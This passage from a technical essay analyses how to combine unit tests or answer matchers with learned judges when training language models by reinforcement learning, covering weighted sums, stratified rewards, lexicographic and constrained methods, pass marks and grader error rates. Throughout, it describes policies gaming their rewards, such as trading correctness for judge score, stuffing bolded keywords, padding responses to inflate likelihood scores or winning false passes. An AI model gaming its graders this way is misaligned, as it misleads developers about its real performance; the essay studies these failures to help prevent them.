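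A bigger uncertainty is the scale of the judge's scores, because Tao and colleagues don't explain how they matched it to the check's 0 and 1 before adding the two. The mean raw score exceeded 40 in one of the judge-only runs. If the sums used raw scores, a pass at w = 0.5 counted for only as much as one point from the judge, and many failing responses could have outranked passing ones. At w = 0.9, a pass would still have counted for only nine points.

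The choice of scale matters because HERO is very close to a weighted sum. When α equals β, its reward is t + 2α·s plus a constant. A weighted sum with bounded scores has the same form, with (1 − w)/w in place of 2α, so HERO at α = 0.05 corresponds to a w of about 0.91. The sum at w = 0.9 gave the check nearly the same nominal weight but did worst on the easy tests. The difference must come from how the two methods scale the judge's scores, from the reweighting, or from chance.

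Even the w = 0.9 result of 55.9% is a bit odd, because it is below both the check alone and the judge alone, which no simple account of the weights predicts. The experiment gives a fairly good reason to rescale a reward model's scores before combining them with a check. To show that separate bands are better than a sum, Tao and colleagues would also have needed a run with w = 0.9 and judge scores rescaled to between 0 and 1 across the whole group.

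### How wide to make the bands

The next table shows HERO's results at three half-widths, after training on easy-to-verify problems or on the half-and-half set. The equivalent w is the weight in a sum with bounded scores that would give the judge the same range:

| Half-width | Equivalent w | Easy set: easy tests | Easy set: HardVerify-Math | Half and half: easy tests | Half and half: HardVerify-Math |
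|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 62.0% | 73.2% | 56.4% | 68.8% |
| 0.10 | 0.83 | 60.3% | 69.8% | 58.8% | 71.4% |
| 0.20 | 0.71 | 59.4% | 68.6% | 58.1% | 69.6% |

The narrowest bands did best when the check was reliable on the training problems, and the middle width did best when half the problems were hard to verify. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the judge's larger role on problems where many responses fail the check. This explanation seems reasonable for groups with both passes and fails, where wider bands give the judge more influence relative to the check. In uniform groups, the width should make no difference if GRPO divides by the standard deviation, because it cancels as w does.

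Most of the differences on HardVerify-Math are within the error expected from 250 problems, so the best width is uncertain. But the comparison with the sums doesn't depend much on the width, since even at a half-width of 0.2, HERO trained on easy-to-verify problems scored higher than the best of the three sums on both measures.

The failing band mattered more than the passing one, probably because it included some correct answers that the check had rejected.

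### Ranking policies instead of responses

A stratified reward scores every passing response above every failing one. As with a weighted sum, though, the policy can still raise its average reward by passing the test less often in exchange for higher judge scores.

Suppose policy X passes the tests 70% of the time with an average judge score of 0.9, and policy Y passes 80% of the time with an average of 0.6. A developer who puts correctness first prefers Y. At w = 0.6, no failing response can outrank a passing one, yet X earns the higher average reward:

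- X: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.78
- Y: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.72

The sum gives X the higher average reward until w reaches 0.75, and a gate can do the same. If the judge's score doesn't depend on whether the response passes, the bonus rule t·(1 + λj) gives X an average of 0.7 × (1 + 0.9λ) and Y an average of 0.8 × (1 + 0.6λ). X's average is higher once λ exceeds about 0.67.

Training increases the average reward, which depends on the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order. A policy can therefore make up for a few responses dropping from the passing band to the failing one by moving many others up within their bands.

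Narrow bands discourage this trade. If the reward is t + 2αj with α = 0.05, X averages 0.79 and Y averages 0.86, and X wins only when α is above about 0.167. But HERO's rescaling weakens this protection. Suppose the judge scores in a group would all tie, except that some responses have a habit that adds 0.01 to the score. Without rescaling, the habit adds 0.001 to the reward, enough to offset a drop of 0.1 percentage points in the pass rate. With rescaling, it can move a response from the bottom of its band to the top, which adds 0.1 to the reward and can offset a drop of up to 10 percentage points.

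Narrowing the bands further doesn't rule out the trade entirely. The test result of one response is 0 or 1, but the pass rate of a policy is continuous, so Debreu's result applies to policies. No formula that turns a pass rate and an average judge score into one number can rank all policies lexicographically.

The developer may not want strict priority anyway. Few people would accept unreadable code to raise the pass rate from 79.9% to 80%, and reliably telling those two rates apart takes more than a million graded responses from each policy. A more useful goal is to keep the pass rate close to the best achievable and improve the judge's score within that limit.

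### Lexicographic reinforcement learning

Lexicographic reinforcement learning keeps the rewards separate. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) defines the target policies in stages. The first stage keeps only the policies whose average on the most important reward is within a tolerance of the maximum. The second stage keeps whichever of these do best on the second reward, and so on. Suppose the unit-test pass rate is the first reward, the best achievable rate is 80% and the tolerance is 2 points. The first stage then removes any policy with a pass rate below 78%, whatever its judge score.

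Some of their algorithms use action values, which estimate the future reward from taking a given action in a given situation. The agent keeps a separate estimate for each reward. To choose an action, it first discards any whose value for the top-priority reward is more than τ below the best, then picks the remaining action with the highest value for the second reward.

Skalse and colleagues describe the 1998 algorithm of Gábor and colleagues as the special case with τ = 0. With zero tolerance, two actions tie only if their estimates are exactly equal, which seldom happens while the agent is learning from random samples. The second reward then has very little influence, like the readability score that only breaks ties between continuous correctness scores.

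Skalse and colleagues prove that their method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if the tolerance τ is positive and smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions. A developer generally can't know that difference in advance. For larger tolerances, they prove a weaker guarantee that the eventual loss on the first reward is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor applied to later rewards.

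Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, are less confident about this family of methods. They describe the few earlier approaches as heuristics without theoretical guarantees, because the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the values of the actions that follow, doesn't apply to them. They add that some of these methods fail to reach the goal of the task.

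The objection has less force for a language model that gets one reward at the end of each response, because we can treat the whole response as a single action. But there are far too many possible responses to store a value for each, so the policy-gradient version of Skalse and colleagues' method, which adjusts the policy's parameters directly, is a better fit. For a test and a judge, it would work like this:

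1. Train on the test until the pass rate stops improving. Call that rate p*.
2. Train to increase the average judge score while keeping the pass rate at or above p* − τ.

The second step uses a *Lagrange multiplier*, an adjustable price on the pass rate. The policy maximises

average judge score + λ·(pass rate − p* + τ)

and after each update, λ changes by a small multiple of the shortfall, p* − τ − pass rate, but never goes below 0. (This λ is unrelated to the bonus in the gate.) When the pass rate is below the floor, λ rises and the test counts for more. When the pass rate is above the floor, λ falls and the judge gains influence.

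At any moment this is a weighted sum with w = λ/(1 + λ), but the weight changes with the measured pass rate. Skalse and colleagues run both stages at once rather than finishing one before starting the next. They use different learning rates, so that the lower-priority reward changes the policy more slowly.

Suppose the policy can mix X and Y, the best pass rate is Y's 80%, and the floor is 78%. Behaving like X on 20% of responses meets the floor exactly and raises the average judge score from 0.60 to 0.66. No fixed weight reliably produces this mixture. Pure X earns the highest reward when λ is below 3 (equivalent to w = 0.75), and pure Y does when λ is above 3. At exactly 3, every mixture earns the same reward. An adaptive multiplier would instead move back and forth around 3, so that the policy meets the floor on average. A KL penalty makes the switch from X to Y more gradual.

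### Training with a fixed floor or ceiling

Constrained training uses the same multiplier, but the developer sets the floor directly instead of first finding the best achievable pass rate. Skalse and colleagues point out that the two problems generally have different solutions. If the policy could reach a pass rate of 80% and the developer sets the floor at 75%, training may give up 5 points of pass rate for a better judge score. If the floor is 85%, the policy can never reach it, and λ keeps rising until the judge score has almost no effect on training.

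Measuring the achievable range first makes it easier to choose a sensible floor. In an experiment on a dataset of responses rated for helpfulness and safety, *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) sets the helpfulness floor 70% of the way from the starting policy's average helpfulness to a greedy policy's. The final policy uses the multiplier's average over all iterations instead of its last value, which helps if the multiplier oscillates.

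The learned policy in that experiment only chooses between two existing responses to each prompt. It can't write new text that exploits a grader, so the result doesn't show how well a floor holds up against reward hacking. A floor on the test pass rate can also fail if the policy finds a way to get false passes, because the measured rate can stay above the floor while true correctness falls.

A developer can also constrain the judge's score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version of a method that Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023. This version begins with a trial run that maximises the reward model's score with no KL penalty, while a separate "gold" model evaluates the responses. The gold score rises and then falls. The developer bases a constraint in the real run on the reward model's score at the point where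 the gold score peaked.

A limit of this kind might have stopped the policy from pursuing higher scores after accuracy began to fall in the judge-only run by Tao and colleagues that collapsed on hard-to-verify problems. The limit requires a trustworthy second measure for the trial run, and the turning point may move if the policy finds a different way to get high scores from the judge. The multiplier can also react too slowly. According to the same paper, passing it through a tanh function, which flattens out at large values, can keep it high long after the policy meets the constraint.

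*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds constraints to GRPO, where group normalisation cancels the multiplier λ in uniform groups, just as it cancels w. At a pass rate of 95% with eight rollouts, about two-thirds of groups are uniform, so raising λ leaves most of the judge's influence unchanged. If updates from those groups are lowering the pass rate, raising λ can counteract this only through the remaining third. Without the division by the standard deviation, a higher λ could again outweigh the judge's contribution.

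Constraints can also apply to individual responses. Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, uses several judges, some rule-based and some language models, to decide whether each response meets requirements such as a correct answer. Training then favours responses that meet the requirements and have high reward-model scores. This resembles a gate more than a floor on the pass rate, and a gate can still favour X over Y.

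## Setting a pass mark for the judge

CGPO's judges only classify a response as meeting a requirement or not. A developer can turn any graded judge's score, j, into the same kind of verdict by choosing a pass mark, θ. A response is approved if j is at or above θ, and the reward then uses 1 for an approved response and 0 for any other, instead of j.

### What a pass mark keeps and discards

The four working median functions, with judge scores of 0.70, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.70, got advantages as large as ±1.41 under GRPO, even though the score differences may have been noise. With a pass mark of 0.5, all four pass, so their rewards are equal and the judge has no effect on the update.

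A pass mark also limits the damage from a reward model with unbounded scores. If the mark is 7, a score of 40 gets the same reward as a score of 8, so the policy gains nothing by pushing scores far above the mark.

A pass mark also removes real differences between scores on the same side of it. A function with a score of 0.55 and one with 0.95 both count as approved, so the policy gets no extra reward for the second. Adding another mark at 0.8 would separate them, but with enough marks we would be back to the graded score and its noise.

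Noise still matters near the mark. If a response's average score is a distance d from θ and the judge's errors are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the chance that one grading puts it on the wrong side is Φ(−d/σ). With σ = 0.1, that is 50% for a response exactly at the mark, 31% at a distance of 0.05, 16% at 0.1 and 2% at 0.2. In the group above, a mark of 0.70 would reject only the function that scored 0.68, and GRPO would give it an advantage of −1.73. If there is a range where few scores fall, it is therefore better to put the mark there.

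With some judges, the choice of pass mark makes little difference. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to reason about a response and then write a quality label, and used the probability of the positive label as the score. 42.3% of the scores were below 0.1 and 46.0% were above 0.9, probably because the reasoning had usually determined the label before the model wrote it. Moving the pass mark from 0.1 to 0.9 would therefore change only about 12% of the verdicts. Yang and colleagues describe a related problem with judges that score translations one at a time. These judges often give the top score to several translations of clearly different quality, so no pass mark can separate them.

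### Choosing the mark

Tao and colleagues measured how well their 7-billion-parameter reward model recognises right answers at four pass marks. Three language models each answered the 250 problems in HardVerify-Math, which gave 750 responses:

| Pass mark | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Difference | Approved answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 45.3 points | 67.7% |
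| 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 50.7 points | 72.7% |
| 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 49.9 points | 76.6% |
| 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 44.3 points | 78.5% |

If approval earns a reward of 1, the difference column is the gap between the average rewards of right and wrong answers, which is the factor 1 − p − q in the formula from Cai and colleagues. The gap is largest at a mark of 3, but it is only 0.8 percentage points larger there than at 5. About 75 of the 750 responses scored between those two marks, so the standard error of that 0.8-point difference is roughly 2 percentage points.

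The largest gap is the right target only if the two kinds of error matter in a particular proportion. More generally, let h be the share of responses that are right, R the share of right responses approved, and F the share of wrong responses approved. The expected cost per response is

h·(1 − R)·(cost of a false fail) + (1 − h)·F·(cost of a false pass)

The accuracies that Tao and colleagues report imply that h is about 0.51. Suppose a false fail counts as a loss of 1 and a false pass as a loss of 3. The expected loss per 100 responses is then about 72, 57, 48 and 46 at marks of 1, 3, 5 and 7, so 7 is the best of the four. A mark of 3 is best if a false pass counts between about 0.6 and 1.15 times as much as a false fail, and a mark of 5 is best between about 1.15 and 2.1 times.

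Rejecting every response would give a total penalty of 51 in this example, hardly more than the best mark gives. If the penalty for a false pass is more than about 3.6 times the penalty for a false fail, rejecting everything gives a lower total penalty than any of the four marks. A mark above 7 might still do better, but the table doesn't include one.

There is good reason to treat false passes as worse than false fails in training. A false fail withholds the reward from a right answer, but similar answers will usually still earn it, whereas a false pass can reinforce a habit that earns more false passes. A lower pass mark may be fine for a judge that grades only the readability of code that has passed its tests, because a mistaken approval there just means slightly untidy code.

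The best mark also depends on how often the policy is right. If only 10% of responses were right and the judge's error rates stayed the same, just 28% of the responses approved at a mark of 7 would be right. The judge could still be useful, because right answers would get approval more often than wrong ones. In a large group, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the average difference between their advantages

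(R − F) / √(A·(1 − A))

where A is the share of all responses approved. For h = 0.1, this comes to 0.91, 1.04, 1.10 and 1.06 at the four marks, so a mark of 5 gives the strongest signal. For h = 0.51, it is a mark of 3. In practice, the judge's error rates probably do change on harder problems, so a developer should measure them there.

### A pass mark for instruction following

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) used a pass mark to correct a side effect of training only on a programmatic check. Their prompts combine a task with constraints that a program can check, such as using a word at least five times. In one prompt, the task was to find the price cut that would maximise a flower shop's profit, and the answer had to have at least 972 words, certain keywords and highlighted sections. A policy trained only on the constraints ignored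 the task and repeated the keywords in bold.

To discourage this, they added a general reward model. If V is the reward for the constraints met and S is the reward model's score, the final reward is

- V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7
- V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
- V if V ≤ 0

They chose 7 because it was near the reward model's average score on a large set of responses.

With one constraint worth 1 point, a response earns 2 if it meets the constraint and the judge approves it, 0.5 if it only meets the constraint, and 0 if it fails the constraint. This reward is half of t·(1 + 3a), where a is 1 for approval and 0 otherwise, so it works like the bonus gate with λ = 3. With a bonus this large, raising the approval rate among passing responses from 50% to 70% would offset losing 19% of the passes.

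With several constraints worth 1 point each, approval is worth one and a half constraints, so an approved response that meets one constraint scores higher (2) than a rejected response that meets two (1.5). If V were instead the share of constraints met, the deduction would leave a rejected response that met one constraint out of five with −0.3, which is less than it would get for meeting none.

The results for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model show a clear trade-off. IFEval and IFBench measure how often responses meet constraints, and IFBench uses types of constraint that were absent from training. AlpacaEval 2 measures general chat quality:

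| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Check only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Check and judge with a pass mark | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Adding the judge restored most of the lost chat quality, but the gain on IFBench was only 4.5 points, compared with 19.1 from check-only training. Pyatkin and colleagues call the loss in instruction following slight, which describes the IFEval result better than the IFBench one. Shorter training may explain part of the gap, since the run with the judge lasted 1,100 steps with 8 samples per prompt, compared with about 2,000 steps and 16 samples in their usual setup.

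Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested a gentler version. A response that met at least one constraint earned a small bonus, α, if its judge score exceeded the judge's average on the training set, and lost nothing if it scored lower. In their own method, described below, α is 0.1.

Starting from the same Tülu model, they reached 28.1% on IFBench with the starting policy as its own judge and 26.9% with a stronger, 30-billion-parameter judge. These figures are close to the 30 that Pyatkin and colleagues reported, even though the bonus was apparently much smaller. Group normalisation may partly explain this, because it cancels α in any group whose responses all meet the same number of constraints.

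Training with the stronger judge produced better answers, with an average quality of 5.43 out of 10, compared with 4.64 for the weaker judge. But the evaluation used the same grading prompt as the judges in training, which probably favoured both policies.

### How training undermines a fixed mark

A pass mark that suits the policy at the start of training may not suit it later. Suppose training adds 4 points to every response's score without making more of the responses correct. The responses that pass a mark of 7 are then the same ones that passed a mark of 3 before. In the HardVerify-Math figures, this raises the share of wrong answers approved from 18.1% to 33.5%. Adding another 2 points to every score would raise it to 46.4%.

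The pass mark also separates responses less often as the judge's average score moves away from it. If scores are Gaussian and the mark starts at their average, half of all responses pass, and about 99% of groups of eight contain both passes and fails. The share of mixed groups falls to 75% once the average is one standard deviation above the mark, 17% at two, and 1% at three.

In the judge-only run that collapsed, the average score rose by more than 25 points in 100 steps, so nearly every output would eventually have passed any mark in the table. But that run rewarded raw scores. A policy rewarded only for reaching 7 gains nothing more by scoring 30, so its average score should rise more slowly.

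It can be fine for the judge to approve every response. If the responses really have improved, the policy has met the standard the developer set, and it would lose the bonus if it slipped back below the mark. But if scores rose because the policy found something the judge overrates, the mark rewards those responses as much as good ones.

### Marks relative to the group

One remedy is to adjust the pass mark as the policy changes, for example by passing responses that score above their group's average. Unless all the responses in a group tie, some will then pass and others fail, however high the scores become.

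This relies on the judge to rank responses to the same prompt, which it may do well even if its absolute scores have drifted. Tao and colleagues tested their reward model on rollouts from one training step, treating the answer check as correct. For each group, they calculated the probability that a random passing response outscored a random failing one. The median was 0.92, but in 13.7% of groups the probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, close to guessing.

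A group-relative pass mark has no fixed standard, so the best of eight bad responses passes and the worst of eight good ones fails, even if the scores within each group differ only by noise.

Asking the judge to compare responses directly can improve the ranking, as Yang and colleagues found with translations. In *RRC*'s self-competitive ranking, the judge compares every pair of responses in a group, and a response's reward is proportional to the number of others it beats. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses a similar reward, the share of comparisons a response wins, as a baseline on long-form writing.

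Pairwise verdicts can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Wang and colleagues resolve cycles by accepting the verdicts with the most lopsided votes first and discarding any later verdict that would complete a cycle.

The paper's published algorithm turns win counts into a strict ranking, so the rewards in a group of eight are always proportional to 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7. The top response gets an advantage of +1.53 whether it is far better than the others or almost identical to them, even though the paper argues that win counts reflect how much better one response is than another. A pass mark was supposed to prevent this amplification of small differences.

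### Marks set by reference answers

A developer can instead compare each response with reference answers to the same prompt. In the second version of *RRC*, a fixed reference policy generates eight answers in advance, and a response's reward is proportional to how many of them it beats. These answers serve as pass marks that vary with the difficulty of the prompt. Two responses that beat the same number of answers receive the same reward, so a small difference in quality often has no effect.

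Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on open-ended prompts, with no test of correctness. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter judge and a policy that reasoned before answering:

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Score from a conventional reward model | 33.2% | 8.2 hours |
| Judge's probability that the response beats one reference | 35.8% | 10.5 hours |
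| Wins within the group | 38.7% | 13.2 hours |
| Wins against eight references | 39.4% | 10.6 hours |
| Wins within the group, eight votes per comparison | 40.0% | 15.2 hours |
| Wins against eight references, eight votes per comparison | 41.3% | 11.8 hours |

The advantage of ranking doesn't seem to come from extra judging. With a smaller judge and the same number of judge calls for each method, the probability method reached at most 32.8%, compared with 36.4% for wins within the group and 35.8% for wins against references.

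The training times are a little puzzling, because comparing eight responses with eight references takes 64 comparisons, while comparing the eight responses with each other takes only 28. A group of m responses has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so using references reduces the number of judge calls only when the group is larger or there are fewer references.

Fixed references can also become outdated. Once nearly every response beats all eight, the rewards tie, as they do when every response clears a fixed mark. *RRC* argues against drawing references from the current policy, because the same response would then earn less as the policy improved. This objection is weaker under GRPO, because subtracting the group mean cancels any drop that affects all responses equally. Occasionally replacing the references is probably a reasonable compromise in a long training run.

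Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, uses reference answers to set a lower and an upper mark for each prompt. It needs no separate judge because its score is the average log-probability per token that a frozen copy of the starting policy assigns to the response, given the request without its constraints. The lower mark is the score of the starting policy's answer to the full prompt, and the upper mark is the score of its answer to the request alone. A response that scores between the marks gets the bonus if it meets any constraint. A response below the lower mark gets only its constraint reward, and one above the upper mark gets nothing.

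The experiments on Qwen3-1.7B include a useful comparison between a graded score and a pass mark:

| Reward | Constraints met on IFBench | Quality out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 |
| Check only | 41.4% | 2.16 |
| Check and graded likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 |
| Check and lower mark only | 30.7% | 3.51 |
| Check and both marks | 28.8% | 4.01 |

With the graded bonus, the policy learned to write long, repetitive responses, which get high likelihood scores because they are very predictable. The average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens. A lower mark prevented most of the loss in quality, and the upper mark prevented the rest.

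This is fairly good evidence for using a mark when the policy can exploit a score by pushing it to extremes. However, it comes from one small model, and the graded bonus was smaller than the fixed one for typical responses. An upper mark also makes most sense for a score like likelihood, where very high values are themselves suspicious.

### Recalibrating on fresh labels

A mark that follows the group or a set of references can keep the judge's verdicts varied, but the developer needs labels from outside the judge to check whether those verdicts are still right. Every few hundred steps, they can sample new responses, have people or a more thorough check label them, recalculate R and F at several marks, and choose the mark again by the same criterion.

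This doesn't require many labels. With 100 wrong responses and a false-approval rate near 20%, the standard error is 4 points, which is small enough to detect a rise from 18% to 33%. If no mark separates right from wrong responses any more, the developer needs to retrain the judge or stop using it. Labels from a stronger judge are riskier than labels from people, because the stronger judge may make the same errors as the first, as the large judge did in the experiments of Liu, Yu and colleagues.

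Resetting the pass mark to the judge's latest average score takes less work but can do harm. If the policy has learned to exploit the judge, the responses that score above the new mark may be the ones that exploit it most.

### Judging the same response several times

Averaging m independent scores of the same response divides the standard deviation of the random error by √m. Suppose the standard deviation for one call is 0.2 and the response's true average score is 0.1 above the mark. A single score falls below the mark 31% of the time, the average of four scores 16% of the time, and the average of 16 scores 2% of the time. Averaging helps little when the true average is almost exactly at the mark. The calls also have to be independent, so repeating an identical call at temperature 0 may add almost nothing.

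Averaging more calls does not reduce a bias that all the calls share. If the judge overrates a certain kind of response by b, and the noise in a single call has standard deviation σ, the root-mean-square error of an average of m calls is √(b² + σ²/m), which never falls below b. Averaging can also make a wrong verdict more likely. If a response deserves a score 0.1 below the pass mark, the judge overrates it by 0.2, and σ = 0.2, then a single call approves it 69% of the time, an average of four calls 84%, and an average of 16 calls 98%.

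Voting on pairs has the same strength and weakness. If each comparison is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote over eight comparisons, with ties settled by a coin toss, is right about 87% of the time. If a bias makes each comparison right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 29% of the time.

In *RRC*, eight votes usually helped. But when the policy answered without reasoning first, voting with the 8-billion-parameter judge and eight references lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 35.2% to 34.8%.

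A developer can sometimes turn a judge's bias into random error. Wang and colleagues randomize which response the judge sees first in each comparison, so a preference for the first response helps each candidate about equally often, and repeated votes can average it out.

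## When the test itself is wrong

Gates and lexicographic rules never rank a failing response above a passing one, whatever the judge's scores. This makes sense only if the test is always right. When the test and the judge both estimate correctness, a high judge score for a failing response, such as the 0.95 for median function C, is evidence that the test failed a correct response, and a gate ignores that evidence.

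### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a share h of responses is right, and the judge approves or rejects each one at some pass mark. Suppose also that the two graders err independently. Among right responses, the judge then approves the same share of those that pass the test as of those that fail it, and likewise among wrong responses. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a response is right are

h/(1 − h) × P(test result | right)/P(test result | wrong) × P(judge's verdict | right)/P(judge's verdict | wrong)

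Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. A pass adds ln(P(pass | right)/P(pass | wrong)), a fail adds ln(P(fail | right)/P(fail | wrong)), and the judge's verdict adds a term of the same form. Each term is a *log-likelihood ratio*. It is positive for a result more common among right responses, negative for one more common among wrong responses, and zero for one that carries no information. The sigmoid function turns the total back into a probability.

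If the test makes no errors, a pass adds +∞ and a fail adds −∞, so the judge can't change the conclusion. The best rule is then a gate. If the test passes some wrong responses and fails some right ones, both terms are finite and the judge's verdict counts too. Let W_t be the difference between what a pass and a fail add, and W_a the difference between what an approval and a rejection add. The total then ranks responses in the same order as a weighted sum of the two verdicts with

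w = W_t/(W_t + W_a)

The error rates now determine the weight, which was a matter of preference when the judge graded readability. The judge's score overrides the test result only if W_a is larger than W_t, meaning the judge is the more informative grader.

### A matcher that rejects right answers

Tao and colleagues measured several automatic graders on the same 750 answers they used to compare pass marks for their reward model. Two of the three rule-based matchers come from verl, a training library, and the third from a separate library called Math-Verify. General-verifier is a language model trained to compare an answer with the reference. I have added the log-likelihood ratios:

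| Grader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepting adds | Rejecting adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| math_reward (verl) | 10.1% | 0.3% | +3.52 | −0.10 |
| math_verify (verl) | 68.4% | 0.0% | +∞ | −1.15 |
| Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% | +3.18 | −0.47 |
| General-verifier | 49.5% | 6.3% | +2.06 | −0.62 |
| Reward model, pass mark 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | +1.13 | −1.07 |

The matchers hardly ever accept a wrong answer, so a pass is strong evidence that the answer is right. A fail is much weaker evidence that it is wrong, and a fail from math_reward is almost no evidence, because that matcher rejects nine out of ten right answers.

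The best of the matchers is math_verify from verl. About 51.5% of the answers are right, so the log-odds that an answer is right start at +0.06. If math_verify fails the answer, the log-odds drop to −1.09, or a 25% chance that it is right. If the reward model then approves the answer, the log-odds return to about +0.04, a 51% chance. If the reward model rejects it too, the chance falls to 10%.

The value for a pass is infinite because the matcher accepted none of the roughly 360 wrong answers in the sample. Its true false-pass rate could still be as high as about 0.8%, in which case a pass would add about 4.4, still far more than the 1.07 the judge's rejection subtracts.

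The 51% depends heavily on what share of all answers are right. If only 10% are right, an answer that fails the test but that the judge approves has about a 10% chance of being right. Groups in which every response fails come mostly from hard prompts, where few answers are right, so the judge's approval is much weaker evidence there than on this benchmark.

### How fast the policy learns from faulty grades

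The developer can use each response's estimated probability of being right as its training reward. The average reward then equals the expected share of right responses, as long as the estimates stay accurate. In the example above, the reward is 1 for a response that passes the test, 0.51 for one that fails but has the judge's approval, and 0.10 for one that fails without that approval.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how errors in a pass-or-fail reward affect GRPO. They treat the policy as choosing between right and wrong responses to a prompt, with a share p of them wrong. Under their simplified model, that share changes at the rate

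−η·(J/σ)·p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate, J is the share of right responses the grader accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. (J is the 1 − p − q of Cai and colleagues, who used p and q for the two error rates.) If J is positive, the wrong share shrinks towards zero however noisy the grader is, and the noise only makes this slower. At J = 0 nothing is learned, and if J is negative, wrong responses take over. Rad and colleagues flipped test results at random while training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python, and accuracy on held-out problems rose or fell according to the sign of J.

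The ratio J/σ is the gap in average advantages that we used to compare pass marks. For a reward with more than two values, J becomes the difference between the average rewards of right and wrong responses. We can therefore use the same ratio to compare ways of combining math_verify with the reward model:

| Reward | J/σ |
|---|---|
| Matcher alone | 1.43 |
| 1 if either grader accepts, otherwise 0 | 1.38 |
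| Estimated probability of being right | 1.56 |

Letting the judge fully overturn a fail from the matcher is slightly worse than ignoring the judge, because about half of the answers that gain credit this way are wrong. Giving each overturned fail about half the reward is better, but speeds up learning by only about 9%. The benefit is larger on a prompt where every response fails the matcher, since the policy would learn nothing from the matcher alone.

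The ratio also shows that the policy's accuracy determines which kind of error slows learning more. Suppose one test fails 60% of right responses and passes 10% of wrong ones, while a second fails 10% of right responses and passes 60% of wrong ones. J is 0.3 for both. When the policy is right 15% of the time, learning is about a quarter slower with the second test, because its many false passes add variation to the reward. Learning is equally fast with either test at 50% accuracy, and about a third slower with the first test at 95%.

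Gupta and Joshi report that in the code experiments of Rad and colleagues, false passes did more harm than false fails at the same J. The policies in those experiments ended with accuracies of roughly 15% to 20%, the range where the model predicts this. Later in training, false fails matter more. Rad and colleagues show that the share of wrong responses eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, if the grader never fails a right response, but only in proportion to 1/t if it has any constant rate of false fails.

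Like the formula from Cai and colleagues, the model covers only errors that the policy can't learn to cause. Once a policy learns to produce wrong responses that the grader accepts, J falls and can become negative.

### Grading the failures

Because the matcher rejects some correct answers, the judge is probably most useful for grading responses that failed. An ablation by Tao and colleagues seems consistent with this. Adding judge scores only to the failing responses in HERO raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on the easy tests and from 62.2% to 68.4% on HardVerify-Math, a larger gain than from adding them only to the passing responses.

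However, the gain may not come from rescued answers. For this experiment, the researchers chose training problems whose answers a program can check, so false fails should have been uncommon. Tao and colleagues attribute the gain to the judge's ability to distinguish better from worse errors, which would help even with a perfect matcher. The 6.2-point rise on HardVerify-Math also amounts to only about 16 problems.

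Training on hard-to-verify problems gives more direct evidence that false fails do harm. After training on these problems with the matcher alone, Qwen3-4B scored 47.4% on the easy tests, slightly below its 48.2% before reinforcement learning. The reward model alone did nearly as well as HERO, so most of HERO's improvement came from having a judge at all. The paper's other model, OctoThinker-8B, improved slightly with the matcher alone, from 33.3% to 34.6%.

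If a pass is conclusive and a fail isn't, only the fails need to go to the judge. Gupta and Joshi describe one method that sends only the rejected answers to a small verifier model. It gained two to three points over the rule alone and added little training time. They point out that its developers didn't report how many wrong answers the verifier accepts, which determines whether the method is safe to use.

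A judge can also correct the reward by checking only a sample of the rejected responses, which lets the developer estimate the matcher's false-fail rate and adjust the size of the updates. According to Gupta and Joshi, the adjustment has to come after group normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it. The adjustment also assumes that false fails are spread evenly over right answers, and it failed in an experiment where the reference answers contained errors that matched the model's own.

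### How often software tests are wrong

Tests for real software make both kinds of error. The best-known benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks, each taken from a bug report in an open-source Python project. The model is given the report and the code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. Experienced engineers screened every task before the benchmark's release in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks, after at least six engineers had reviewed each one. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one test file imports a function by a name that the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the bug report didn't specify.

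OpenAI audited only tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% fault rate isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks it found make up about 16% of the full 500, which is a lower limit on the benchmark's fault rate. The selection also means the audit would mostly find false fails, because a task with tests so weak that almost any fix passes wouldn't have been in the sample.

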